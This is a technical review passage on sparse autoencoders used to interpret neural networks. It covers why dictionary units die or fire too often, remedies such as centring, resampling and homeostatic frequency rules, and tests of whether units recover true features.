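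A common remedy is a balancing loss. As *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains, a stronger loss makes the experts' use more uniform but can harm the main task when balance conflicts with specialisation. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) proposed a rule without such a loss. In the form given by *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), each expert has a bias $b_i$, and after every training step

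$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{E}-\ell_i\right),$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $\ell_i$ is the share of selections that went to expert $i$, and $u$ is a fixed step. The bias affects which experts the router selects but not how much weight their outputs receive. Perrinet's gain similarly affects the selection of a unit and leaves its coefficient unchanged. On models with one and three billion parameters, this rule gave both better balance and better performance than a balancing loss.

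Unlike Group Bias Adaptation, the rule corrects experts both above and below the target, and it gives every expert the same target. Equal loads are easier to justify for experts than for units in a sparse autoencoder. An overloaded expert delays the computation, and each expert is a network that can handle many different features. Because an expert doesn't have to represent only one thing, one can handle a common feature and another several rare ones, with equal loads. A unit in a sparse autoencoder has a single direction, so an equal load is much more likely to force it to split or merge features.

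Researchers have applied the balancing loss to sparse autoencoders, but at the level of experts. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a router sends each activation vector to one of several small TopK autoencoders. The loss is

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of small autoencoders, $f_i$ is the share of inputs sent to autoencoder $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router assigned to it. It is lowest when all of them receive equal shares, and its purpose is to save computation. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes a related design with the same kind of loss.

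Neither loss controls the firing frequency of a single unit. An autoencoder that receives its fair share of inputs can still contain dead and dense units. Dividing the inputs among autoencoders can also make frequencies look more even by duplicating features. For example, if a feature is present on 16% of tokens and those tokens are split evenly among 16 small autoencoders, each autoencoder needs its own unit for the feature, and each unit fires on only 1% of all tokens.

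## Why units die and what reviving them achieves

The homeostatic rules for images deal with units that are rarely selected, and so learn little, because units that learned earlier keep being selected instead. In a sparse autoencoder, a unit can also be dead before training starts, because its random starting weights match the data so poorly that no input can activate it.

### Dead before training starts

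In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on many networks. Almost no units were dead on GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Since the settings were identical, these differences had to come from the activations.

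In the layers with many dead units, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly the same for every input. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A unit with a starting weight of −0.01 on the large entry gets a constant −10 from it. If the unit's weight vector has length 1, the other entries add an amount that varies by only about 1, so the pre-activation almost never rises above zero and the unit is dead. A unit with a weight of +0.01 gets a constant +10 from the same entry, so its pre-activation is positive on every input and the unit is dense.

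More generally, if $\mu$ is the average activation vector and $w_i$ holds the encoder weights of unit $i$, the pre-activation at the start of training is

$$z_i = w_i\cdot\mu + w_i\cdot(x-\mu).$$

Only $w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$ depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as $\gamma=\|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviations of the entries. Across randomly initialised units, the constant term follows a bell curve that is $\gamma$ times as wide as the typical variation of $w_i\cdot(x-\mu)$. Over 100,000 inputs, that variation peaks at about 4.26 standard deviations. A unit whose constant term is further below zero than this never has a positive pre-activation, which gives

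$$P(\text{never positive})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $t$.

With TopK, a unit must also rank among the $k$ largest to activate. For 8,192 units and $k=64$, the share of units that never reach the top 64 is about $\Phi(2.42-4.26/\gamma)$ when the severity $\gamma$ is large. At a severity of 15, roughly that of AlphaFold3, the formulas predict that 39% of units are never positive and 98% never reach the top 64. At a severity of 1, they predict that only one unit in 100,000 is never positive, and GPT-2's severity is below 1.

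Simon and colleagues checked this on 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models. Severity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of units that were never positive and 0.89 with the share that TopK excluded. The formula predicts too many deaths where activations are occasionally extreme, because a single extreme input can activate a unit.

Units also compete in this account, but the winners are those that happen to align with the mean before learning begins. Perrinet's photographs were whitened, which generally removes a constant offset, so this cause probably had little effect in the experiments on images.

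It doesn't explain every dead unit in language models either. Simon and colleagues were able to train autoencoders, mostly with 8,192 units, that had no dead units on any of the language models they compared. Gao and colleagues, who went up to 16 million units, found that the share of units that die at some point during training grows with the size of the autoencoder.

### What training can repair

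An autoencoder subtracts a bias vector from the input before encoding and adds it back after decoding. If training moves this bias to the input mean, the offset disappears. Simon and colleagues studied how long that takes on artificial data.

Units that were positive but outranked recovered fairly quickly. At a severity of 20, they started firing within about 200,000 training steps, once the winning units had learned to reconstruct the mean and reduced their activity. Units that were always negative depended on the bias to recover, and they stayed dead permanently when the researchers froze it. At severities up to 5, the bias captured about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At 30 or more, it had captured only 50% to 70% after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of the units were still dead.

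The bias is slow partly because the live units learn the mean first. Their weights multiply the large inputs, so a small change in a weight has a large effect. Once these units reconstruct the mean, there is little error left for the bias to learn from. With all the weights frozen, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it reached only 87% after a million. This is much like the problem of late learners in sparse coding.

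A homeostatic threshold would not have this difficulty, because its update depends only on whether the unit fired. In the example with a constant −10, Földiák's rule with a target of 5% and a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the threshold by 0.0005 on every silent input. After about 17,000 inputs the threshold is near −8.4, where the unit fires on 5% of inputs. The floor in Group Bias Adaptation could not do this, because that rule never lowers a threshold below zero.

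### Centring the data

The simplest remedy is to start the bias at the centre of the activations, which removes the constant term from the first step onward. This reduced the share of units dead at the start from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It adds no computation once training has begun.

On artificial data with a severity of 40, Simon and colleagues also compared the dictionaries with the true features. The cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest unit's direction averaged 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

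The choice of centre affects how many units are dead at the start. A few tokens with very large activations can pull the mean far from the typical token. In one layer of ModernBERT-Large, a language model, 34.5% of units were dead at the start without centring. Subtracting the mean raised this to 88.3%, while subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced it to zero.

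Centring the activations correctly does not always prevent dead units. In Evo1, a genomic model, four directions out of 4,096 account for 99% of the variance, so TopK can select only units aligned with those four. Even with centring, 73% of units were dead at the start of training and about 58% were dead after it. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction reduced the share of units dead at the start to zero.

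Units that start alive can also die during training if the L1 penalty is strong or the learning rate is high. In an autoencoder trained on an image generator, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of the units, all of which had started alive. Keeping every unit alive can mean losing sparsity. Centred JumpReLU autoencoders trained on AlphaFold3 had no dead units, but more than 640 units were active on each input instead of the intended 64.

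### Restarting a dead unit

A dead unit's weights receive no learning signal, so other methods have to supply one or replace the weights. Bricken and colleagues periodically restarted dead units in directions that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, which is called resampling. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a simple version, which runs every 1,000 training steps:

1. Find the units that fired on fewer than five of the last 256,000 inputs.
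2. In the current batch, find the input with the largest reconstruction error.
3. Set each dead unit's direction to that error, scaled to a standard length.
4. Copy the direction into the unit's encoder weights and set its encoder bias to zero.

The restarted unit responds to inputs like the one the dictionary reconstructed poorly, and adds what was missing from the reconstruction. But the error on one input may contain several missing features. If the dictionary fails to represent "French", "recipe" and "question" on the same token, the new direction is a mixture of all three, and further training has to separate them.

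Taken literally, the rule also gives the same direction to all the units it restarts at the same time. Mendoza-Smith's main design avoids this because each unit can use only its own small random set of the vector's entries, so the same error produces different directions. In an ordinary dictionary, the restarted units would begin as duplicates unless the rule assigned them different inputs.

### Starting the encoder as the decoder's transpose

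Gao and colleagues found two measures important for preventing dead units. One is to initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so each unit's encoder weights start equal to its direction in the dictionary.

A small calculation suggests why it helps to start a unit with encoder weights that match its decoder direction. If the direction has length one and the input has a component of 0.3 along it, the unit fires at 0.3 and adds 0.3 times its direction to the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is otherwise empty, the squared error falls by 0.09, so the unit is useful the first time it fires. With independent random encoder weights, the unit might fire at 0.3 on an input that has no component along its direction. The squared error then rises by 0.09, and training pushes the unit's activity down.

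Transpose initialisation alone may have greatly reduced the number of dead units in some setups. Anthropic's interpretability team reported under 1% dead units in the April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, using transpose initialisation, a revised L1 penalty and no resampling. The team had not tested each change separately, so the result can't be credited to the initialisation alone.

### The auxiliary loss

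Gao and colleagues' other measure is an auxiliary loss that trains dead units to reconstruct the error left by the main reconstruction, as Ayonrinde's does for units in decline. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) use a version of this loss in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*. They count a unit as dead if it has not been among the top $k$ on any of the last five million inputs. On each input, they use the 512 dead units with the largest pre-activations to reconstruct the error, then add the remaining error to the training loss with a weight of 1/32. This lets gradient descent change the dead units' weights even though the units contribute nothing to the main reconstruction. Once a unit's pre-activation is large enough to reach the top $k$, the unit contributes to the main reconstruction and no longer counts as dead.

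On GraphCast, a weather model, dictionaries with few active units took much longer to recover, especially wide ones, and some never revived all their units. Adding units to the sparser dictionaries had no measurable effect on the final error, possibly because many of the added units stayed dead.

The auxiliary loss cannot help a unit whose pre-activation is always negative, because the ReLU in the loss blocks the learning signal. In tests by Simon and colleagues, it also did not make the bias learn faster. It mainly prevented further deaths. When the winning units reduce their activity, some borderline units can drop below zero, and the auxiliary loss helps prevent this. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of units were dead at the end of ordinary training, 25% with the auxiliary loss, and almost none with centring.

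### How many units still die

Without countermeasures, up to 90% of units died. In Gao and colleagues' dictionary of 16 million units, which used both transpose initialisation and the auxiliary loss, only 7% were dead, though that is still about 1.1 million units.

Later figures for dead units are often lower, though mostly for smaller dictionaries. With resampling, Mendoza-Smith reports 0.6% dead units in an ordinary dictionary of 4,096 units and 0.1% to 0.7% in the restricted designs. In a control where units had to share a few fixed sets of entries, 6.2% were dead despite the same resampling rule. Restarting a unit works less well when other units already crowd the directions available to it.

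The January issue of *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes two measures that Anthropic's team has since added. Before training, they set each unit's encoder bias so that the unit fires on a share $10{,}000/M$ of inputs, where $M$ is the number of units. With a million units, each starts by firing on 1% of inputs. They also add a very small penalty whenever a unit is silent, which they found extremely helpful against dead units. Setting the biases from the data also compensates for any constant offset, since a unit with a large negative constant term gets a larger bias.

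### Which remedies are homeostatic?

Few of these remedies keep steering units towards a set level of activity, which is what would make them homeostatic.

| Remedy | When it acts | Which units it changes | Common frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Once, at the start | All | No |
| Transpose initialisation | Once, at the start | All | No |
| Starting biases | Once, at the start | All | Only at the start |
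| Resampling | At intervals | Those below a minimum frequency | No |
| Auxiliary loss | Throughout training | Dead units | No |
| Penalty on silence | Throughout training | Any unit, on inputs where it is silent | No |
| Földiák's threshold rule | Throughout training | All, up or down | Yes |

The starting biases come closest to making units fire equally often, but nothing keeps the frequencies equal during training. Anthropic's sparsity penalty rises from zero throughout training, and as total firing falls, which units keep firing depends on the reconstruction error. The penalty on silent units does little to even out the frequencies. A unit that fires on 0.1% of inputs is penalized on the other 99.9%, and one that fires on 10% is penalized on the other 90%, so the penalty pushes both upwards nearly as often.

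Like a homeostatic rule, resampling depends on how often a unit fires, but it replaces the unit's weights. The resampled unit keeps none of its previous selectivity, unlike a neuron after synaptic scaling.

Neither resampling nor the auxiliary loss addresses dense units, and both stop helping a dead unit once it fires even very rarely. A unit counts as alive under Gao and colleagues' definition if it fires once in ten million tokens, while a unit at the usual limit for dense units fires a million times as often. A dictionary with no dead units can therefore still have units that fire at extremely different rates.

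*Training Deep Spiking Auto-encoders without Bursting or Dying Neurons through Regularization* (Hübotter, Lanillos and Tomczak, 2021) describes penalties that counteract both too little and too much firing in a network where some neurons never fired and others fired constantly. One penalty pulled each neuron's voltage back towards its resting value, which released neurons stuck under strong inhibition, and the other penalized every spike. On handwritten digits, reconstruction error fell from 38.1 to 11.6 with both penalties on all layers, and to 6.8 when the spike penalty applied to only one layer. These penalties are closer to homeostasis than resampling is, but they don't set a common firing rate.

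### What revived units learn

A count of live units can be uninformative because it includes units that rarely fire. In an early replication of Bricken and colleagues' work, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda (2023) trained 16,384 units on a one-layer language model and repeatedly gave new random weights to units that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. At the end, no units were dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000.

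Nearly all of these rare units detected the same thing. For 97.5% of them, the encoder weights had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average, and on one input 95% of them fired together. Their decoder directions, however, had almost nothing in common. Nanda could not find a meaning for the shared encoder direction. Removing the rare units lowered the share of the language model's performance preserved by the reconstruction only from 92% to 91%.

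A second training run from a different random start produced almost the same encoder direction, which at first suggested that the direction was a real property of the language model. But when Nanda prevented the units from using that direction, they converged on a new one.

The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* suggests that units die because some neurons in the language model are always weakly active. After the autoencoder subtracts its bias, these neurons have a nearly constant value, so a weight of the opposite sign on one of them lowers a unit's pre-activation on every input. If a unit has not found a useful direction, the L1 penalty pushes its activity down whenever it fires, which builds up the same suppressing weights in every useless unit. Training thus aligns these units with a constant part of the input, whereas in AlphaFold3 the alignment arises by chance and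 silences units before training. The dead units' directions in the dictionary were indistinguishable from random, as expected if they had never learned anything.

A reader of Nanda's post had similarly suggested that the units were still dying, a slow process because a unit's weights change only when it fires. If so, the units should fire less and less often. But Nanda saw their frequencies drift upwards late in training, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

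Better restarts may avoid some of this waste. Bricken and colleagues used a more elaborate resampling scheme, and in a comparable dictionary 4% of units were dead and 7% were very rare. Nanda thought the simpler restarts might explain the difference but had not tested this. Anthropic's team also reported that its original setup, which included resampling, often produced many dead or nearly identical units in very wide dictionaries. The auxiliary loss has a different weakness, because it trains units to reconstruct whatever the live units missed. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain some unstructured noise, and units trained this way could learn part of it.

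None of these studies scores revived units separately from units that never died. The nearest evidence comes from centring, which prevents deaths instead of reversing them. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 biological concepts had at least one unit in an ESM3 dictionary that detected them well:

| Units in the dictionary | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
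| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Duplicates cannot raise this count, so the additional live units did capture new features. But the number of live units probably does not explain the whole increase. If about three-quarters of the 8,192 units were dead without centring, as in the main run on this layer, about 2,000 were alive. The centred dictionary with 2,048 units had about as many live units and captured 27 more concepts. Its units may have been better because none of them had to represent the mean.

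The gain also shrinks as the dictionary grows. With centring, quadrupling the number of units increased the number of concepts found by only 27%. Simon and colleagues then used a separate protein model to score each unit by how similar its most activating inputs were. In a centred dictionary of 8,192 units, about 5,000 scored above zero, compared with about 1,500 without centring. Almost none of the centred units were dead, so roughly 3,000 fired on inputs with no similarity that this score could detect.

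## What tests of disentanglement show

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model represents, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's dictionary against it. They rely on indirect tests that use, for example, artificial data with known features, autoencoders with random parts, measurements of particular faults, or comparisons between training runs. They have used most of these tests only on autoencoders that don't regulate how often individual units fire, with Group Bias Adaptation as the main exception.

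| Test | What it measures | Use with regulated firing frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | How well units match known features | Group Bias Adaptation, on simpler data than SynthSAEBench |
| Partly random autoencoders | Whether a good score requires learned directions | None found |
| Feature absorption | How often a general unit is wrongly silent | Group Bias Adaptation, on Gemma 2 2B |
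| Agreement between runs | Whether different random starts give the same units | Group Bias Adaptation |
| Interpretability ratings | Whether a description predicts when a unit fires | The quadratic-frequency penalty and Gemma Scope 2 |

### Known features at a realistic scale

SynthSAEBench, the artificial data that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used to study matching pursuit, puts 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. Each input contains 34 of them on average. Their frequencies follow a version of Zipf's law that falls less steeply than $1/r$, where $r$ is a feature's frequency rank. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature can appear only with its parent and never with its siblings. For example, "dog" requires "animal" and excludes "bird".

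One of the benchmark's scores pairs each unit with a different feature and averages the cosines between their directions. Another treats each unit as a detector for the feature it matches best. Precision is the share of the unit's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the unit fires. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,P(\text{both})}{p_{\text{unit}}+p_{\text{feature}}},$$

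where $P(\text{both})$ is the share of inputs on which the feature is present and the unit fires.

Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both scores. Their first 128 units must reconstruct the input as well as they can on their own, then the first 512, and so on, which encourages early units to represent general features. Matryoshka's F1 score peaked at about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to separate. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activities across a whole batch, scored about the same as each other and lower than Matryoshka. Matching pursuit reconstructed the data best, but its units corresponded poorly to the features.

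The number of dead units did not predict these results. Matching pursuit never had dead units, while Matryoshka autoencoders had many at low L0. But keeping units alive did help within the Matryoshka design. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained its dead units on the error left by their own part of the dictionary, fewer units died and the match with the features improved, especially at low L0.

None of the designs regulated how often individual units fired. The L1 and JumpReLU versions had a controller that raised the sparsity penalty when L0 was too high and lowered it when L0 was too low, but the training loss determined how firing was distributed across units.

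The F1 formula shows how strict equal use would fare on this benchmark. Since a unit and a feature can't occur together more often than the rarer of them occurs alone,

$$F_1\le\frac{2\min(p_{\text{unit}},\,p_{\text{feature}})}{p_{\text{unit}}+p_{\text{feature}}}.$$

With 4,096 units and an L0 of 25, every unit would fire on 0.61% of inputs. A unit for a feature present on 40% of inputs could then score at most 0.03, and one for a feature present on 0.05% at most 0.15, even if the unit's direction matched the feature's exactly. Only features with frequencies near 0.61% could have good detectors.

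### Equal features and unequal features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also ran four designs on SynthSAEBench. Their measure of feature match was the average of the highest cosines between true and learned directions:

| Design | Variance explained, $k=20$ | Feature match, $k=20$ | Variance explained, $k=100$ | Feature match, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
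| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Matryoshka came last here, although it had matched the features best in the benchmark's tests. The two studies used different training settings and matching rules, and the benchmark's tests did not include plain TopK. A homeostatic rule that improved one of these scores would therefore need testing under more than one set of training settings.

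For their main artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present per input. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 units and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. Every feature occurred on 0.625% of inputs in one version of the data, while the frequencies in the other ranged from about 6% to three in a million.

Conditions are most favourable for equal use of units when all features are equally common. In that case, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features without needing a rule for how often each unit fires. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three features had a unit whose direction matched theirs with a cosine above 0.8.

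When features differed in frequency, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other methods recovered 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones. A homeostatic rule might give neglected units more chances to learn the rare features. But if it held every unit's firing rate at 0.625%, a unit for the rarest feature would fire about 2,000 times as often as that feature occurs. The study did not test such a rule, so it does not show whether a temporary boost early in training would help.

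### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, to test whether an autoencoder needs to learn its directions to score well. They compared ordinary trained autoencoders with three restricted versions. One kept its decoder directions at their random starting values. Another kept its encoder weights random. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its starting value at 0.8 or above.

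The results for BatchTopK with 160 active units were:

| Version | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the best single unit identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing the units can alter one fact without altering others, for example making the model say that Paris is in Japan but still say that its people speak French. On automated interpretability ratings, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90.

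Good concept detection is weak evidence that training found the model's features, because some of tens of thousands of random directions will line up with a given concept by chance. The low number of dead units is also weak evidence, since few units were dead even when part of the autoencoder was frozen. About 0.5% were dead with a frozen decoder and 1% with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.1% after full training.

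No single random baseline matched fully trained autoencoders on every measure, so the claim that random baselines "match" them is too strong. Across two designs and three model layers, the fully trained versions were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons of concept detection and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

The soft-frozen version is also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen unit has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature with a cosine of 0.8, but 0.6 is still a substantial match, since unrelated directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is the cleaner baseline, and it did much worse on reconstruction and editing.

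These results make interpretability ratings weaker evidence for frequency penalties. A more convincing test would be to freeze part of a regulated autoencoder, train the rest with the same homeostatic rule, and measure how far its scores fall. If the partly frozen version did as well as the fully trained one, the scores would be poor evidence that the regulated autoencoder's units had learned features.

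### Why a general unit stays silent

Chanin and colleagues prove that feature absorption, a more specific fault, can lower the training loss without worsening reconstruction. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be orthogonal unit vectors, with $f_1$ the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for whatever else is distinctive about the word "short". The activation is $f_1+f_2$ on the token "short", and on other words that start with S it contains $f_1$ but not $f_2$.

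Suppose the general unit has encoder weights $f_1-\delta f_2$ and direction $f_1$, while the unit for "short" has encoder weights $f_2$ and direction $f_2+\delta f_1$. The number $\delta$ measures absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. On "short", the general unit's activity is $1-\delta$ and the specific unit's is 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2.$$

The reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$, but the sum of the activities is $2-\delta$. An L1 penalty therefore favours complete absorption, where only the other unit fires. An L0 penalty also falls when the general unit stops firing. In TopK, another unit can then be active in its place, which can reduce the reconstruction error.

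In the real example, on Gemma 2 2B, the "short" unit's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction that best detected an initial S, about a fifth of the main S unit's cosine. But the "short" unit was about five times as active on "short" as the main unit was on the words it detected, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

To measure absorption more widely, Chanin and colleagues trained a classifier for each letter and identified the units that normally detected that letter. They then examined words that the classifier got right but that did not activate those units. A word counted as absorbed if one other unit had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and that unit's direction partly matched the classifier's. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in autoencoders with more units or a lower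 L0.

This measure probably misses many cases, because it excludes words where several units share the absorbed feature or where the general unit still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already moved the spelling information to another token. SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this by measuring how much each unit contributes to the classifier's direction, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains.

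### What a frequency penalty might add

A penalty on frequent firing should make absorption more attractive. Suppose the S unit ought to fire on 8% of tokens, including the 1% that are "short". Absorbing "short" lowers its frequency to 7%. The L0 penalty falls by 0.01, taking $\lambda$ as 1. With $\omega_0=0.1$, the quadratic-frequency penalty falls from

$$0.08\left(1+\frac{0.08}{0.1}\right)=0.144\quad\text{to}\quad0.07\left(1+\frac{0.07}{0.1}\right)=0.119.$$

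Under the frequency penalty, absorption reduces the penalty by 0.025, which is 2.5 times the reduction under the L0 penalty. The difference would be smaller if the two autoencoders had the same L0, because the frequency penalty would then need a smaller $\lambda$. Relative to the penalty for one firing of a unit active on 0.5% of tokens, the reduction would be about 2.3 times that under the L0 penalty, or eight times with $\omega_0=0.01$. The extra reduction is largest for the most general units and shrinks as they stop firing on more words.

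The claim that the quadratic-frequency penalty worsens absorption is an inference from the formulas, and a search found no published absorption score to test it. The closest available result is for Group Bias Adaptation, which regulates firing frequencies without adding a penalty to the loss and had a low absorption score on Gemma 2 2B. This result doesn't refute the argument about penalties, but it does show that regulating firing frequencies doesn't always worsen absorption.

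*Feature Hedging* (2025) shows why one setting may not suit features of different frequencies. Its experiment used Matryoshka autoencoders with a coefficient that trades absorption against hedging, in which a unit mixes in correlated features that the dictionary can't represent separately. When three child features occurred with probabilities of 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, no value of the coefficient suited all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. A common target frequency for these three children would cause a similar problem, although the coefficient itself does not control firing frequencies.

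### The wrong total

An experimenter has to set the total amount of firing correctly before deciding how to share it among units. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrates this with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the correct L0 (the average number of units active per input) is 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. The autoencoder learned all five features correctly with an L0 of 2 but mixed them with an L0 of 1.8, even though training at 1.8 started from the correct dictionary.

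The units for the last four features each acquired a component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative. The four uncorrelated features did not mix with one another.

This pattern follows from the reconstruction error. Suppose the first feature's unit cannot fire. The second feature's unit can partly make up for it by adding

$$c=P(\text{first}\mid\text{second})-P(\text{first}\mid\text{no second})$$

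times the first feature's direction whenever it fires, while the decoder bias supplies the average on other inputs. If the first feature is present on 60% of inputs with the second and about 27% of those without it, $c$ is 0.33. Its share of the squared error then falls from 0.24 to 0.21. A negative correlation makes $c$ negative, and for independent features it is zero.

Equal use does not solve this problem, because it redistributes firings without raising their average number from 1.8 to the 2 that the features require. It would be the right goal here, since all five features are equally common, each occurring in 40% of inputs. But with an L0 of 1.8, each unit would fire on only 36% of inputs and miss at least a tenth of its feature's occurrences. Other units could still reduce the error by adding a little of the missing feature when they fire, and a rule that keeps all five at 36% would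 not prevent this. The experiment did not impose such a rule.

When L0 is set too low, an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs much better by mixing features than by separating them. In a larger test with 50 features and a correct L0 of 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set L0 to 5. The trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. Anyone choosing between the two by reconstruction at equal sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary. Every unit in the trained autoencoder mixed features. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixtures, but many units remained correct.

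On SynthSAEBench, having too many units active per input did less damage than having too few. In runs by Korznikov and colleagues, all four designs matched the features' directions better with 100 active units than with 20, although the average input contains 34 features. Their measure does not reflect whether each unit fires at the right times, so it may have missed some of the harm.

The correct L0, the average number of units active per token, is unknown for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 units on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Small groups of units detected concepts best at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100. At an L0 of 750, some units seemed to have become purer and others more mixed, which suggests that this L0 was too high for some units and too low for others.

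JumpReLU degraded less than BatchTopK at high L0, possibly because each of its units has its own threshold. If so, this supports regulating units individually, but not making them all fire equally often. A fair test of a homeostatic rule should cover several values of L0, because if L0 is always too low, all the dictionaries may mix features, and the one with the lowest error may mix them the most.

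### Larger dictionaries

The right number of units is just as uncertain. Larger dictionaries tend to split features into more specific ones, and the unit for the general feature can disappear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate units for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. If the language model uses the general category, the more detailed dictionary is missing a feature that matters.

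Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries approach a complete list of basic features. They trained eight autoencoders on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units each, and transferred units from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some transferred units lowered the reconstruction error because they captured information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others duplicated what it already represented and lowered the error only when they replaced the corresponding old units.

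Some of the replacements combined several old units instead of dividing one more finely. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first and found, for instance, that a unit for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

Their illustration of such combinations also exposes a limit of equal use. Imagine coloured shapes with three possible colours and three possible shapes, all nine combinations being equally common. A dictionary can have one unit for each colour and each shape, or one for each combination:

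| Dictionary | Units | Firing frequency of each | L0 | Sum of squared frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 33.3% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Combinations | 9 | 11.1% | 1 | 0.11 |

Each dictionary uses all its units equally often, so balance gives no reason to prefer either. An L0 penalty is half as large for the combinations as for the separate features, and a penalty on squared frequencies is a sixth as large. The frequency penalty therefore gives a stronger incentive than the L0 penalty to replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square".

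Researchers can discourage such combinations without changing how often units fire. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes autoencoders trained with a penalty on units whose directions can be built from simpler ones. Their units fired together less often than those of an ordinary autoencoder, after correcting for firing frequency, and scored higher on interpretability. Both versions had an L0 of 64 and similar distributions of firing frequencies. On GPT-2 Large, the best penalized version had no dead units and the ordinary one had only two, so a difference in dead units could not explain the improvement.

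*C²R* (2026) aims to reduce splitting and absorption with a penalty that depends on how similar the units' directions are. Applying the penalty to random pairs would force unrelated features to merge. Firing frequencies alone don't show whether units are duplicates or unrelated.

*Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) predicts that, in an autoencoder without a decoder, a term based on the variance of each unit's activity will prevent dead units, but the live ones may still duplicate each other. Preventing that requires another term that reduces the correlations between units. Földiák's network also handled the two problems separately, with thresholds that kept units active and inhibitory connections that reduced their correlations.

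### Agreement between training runs

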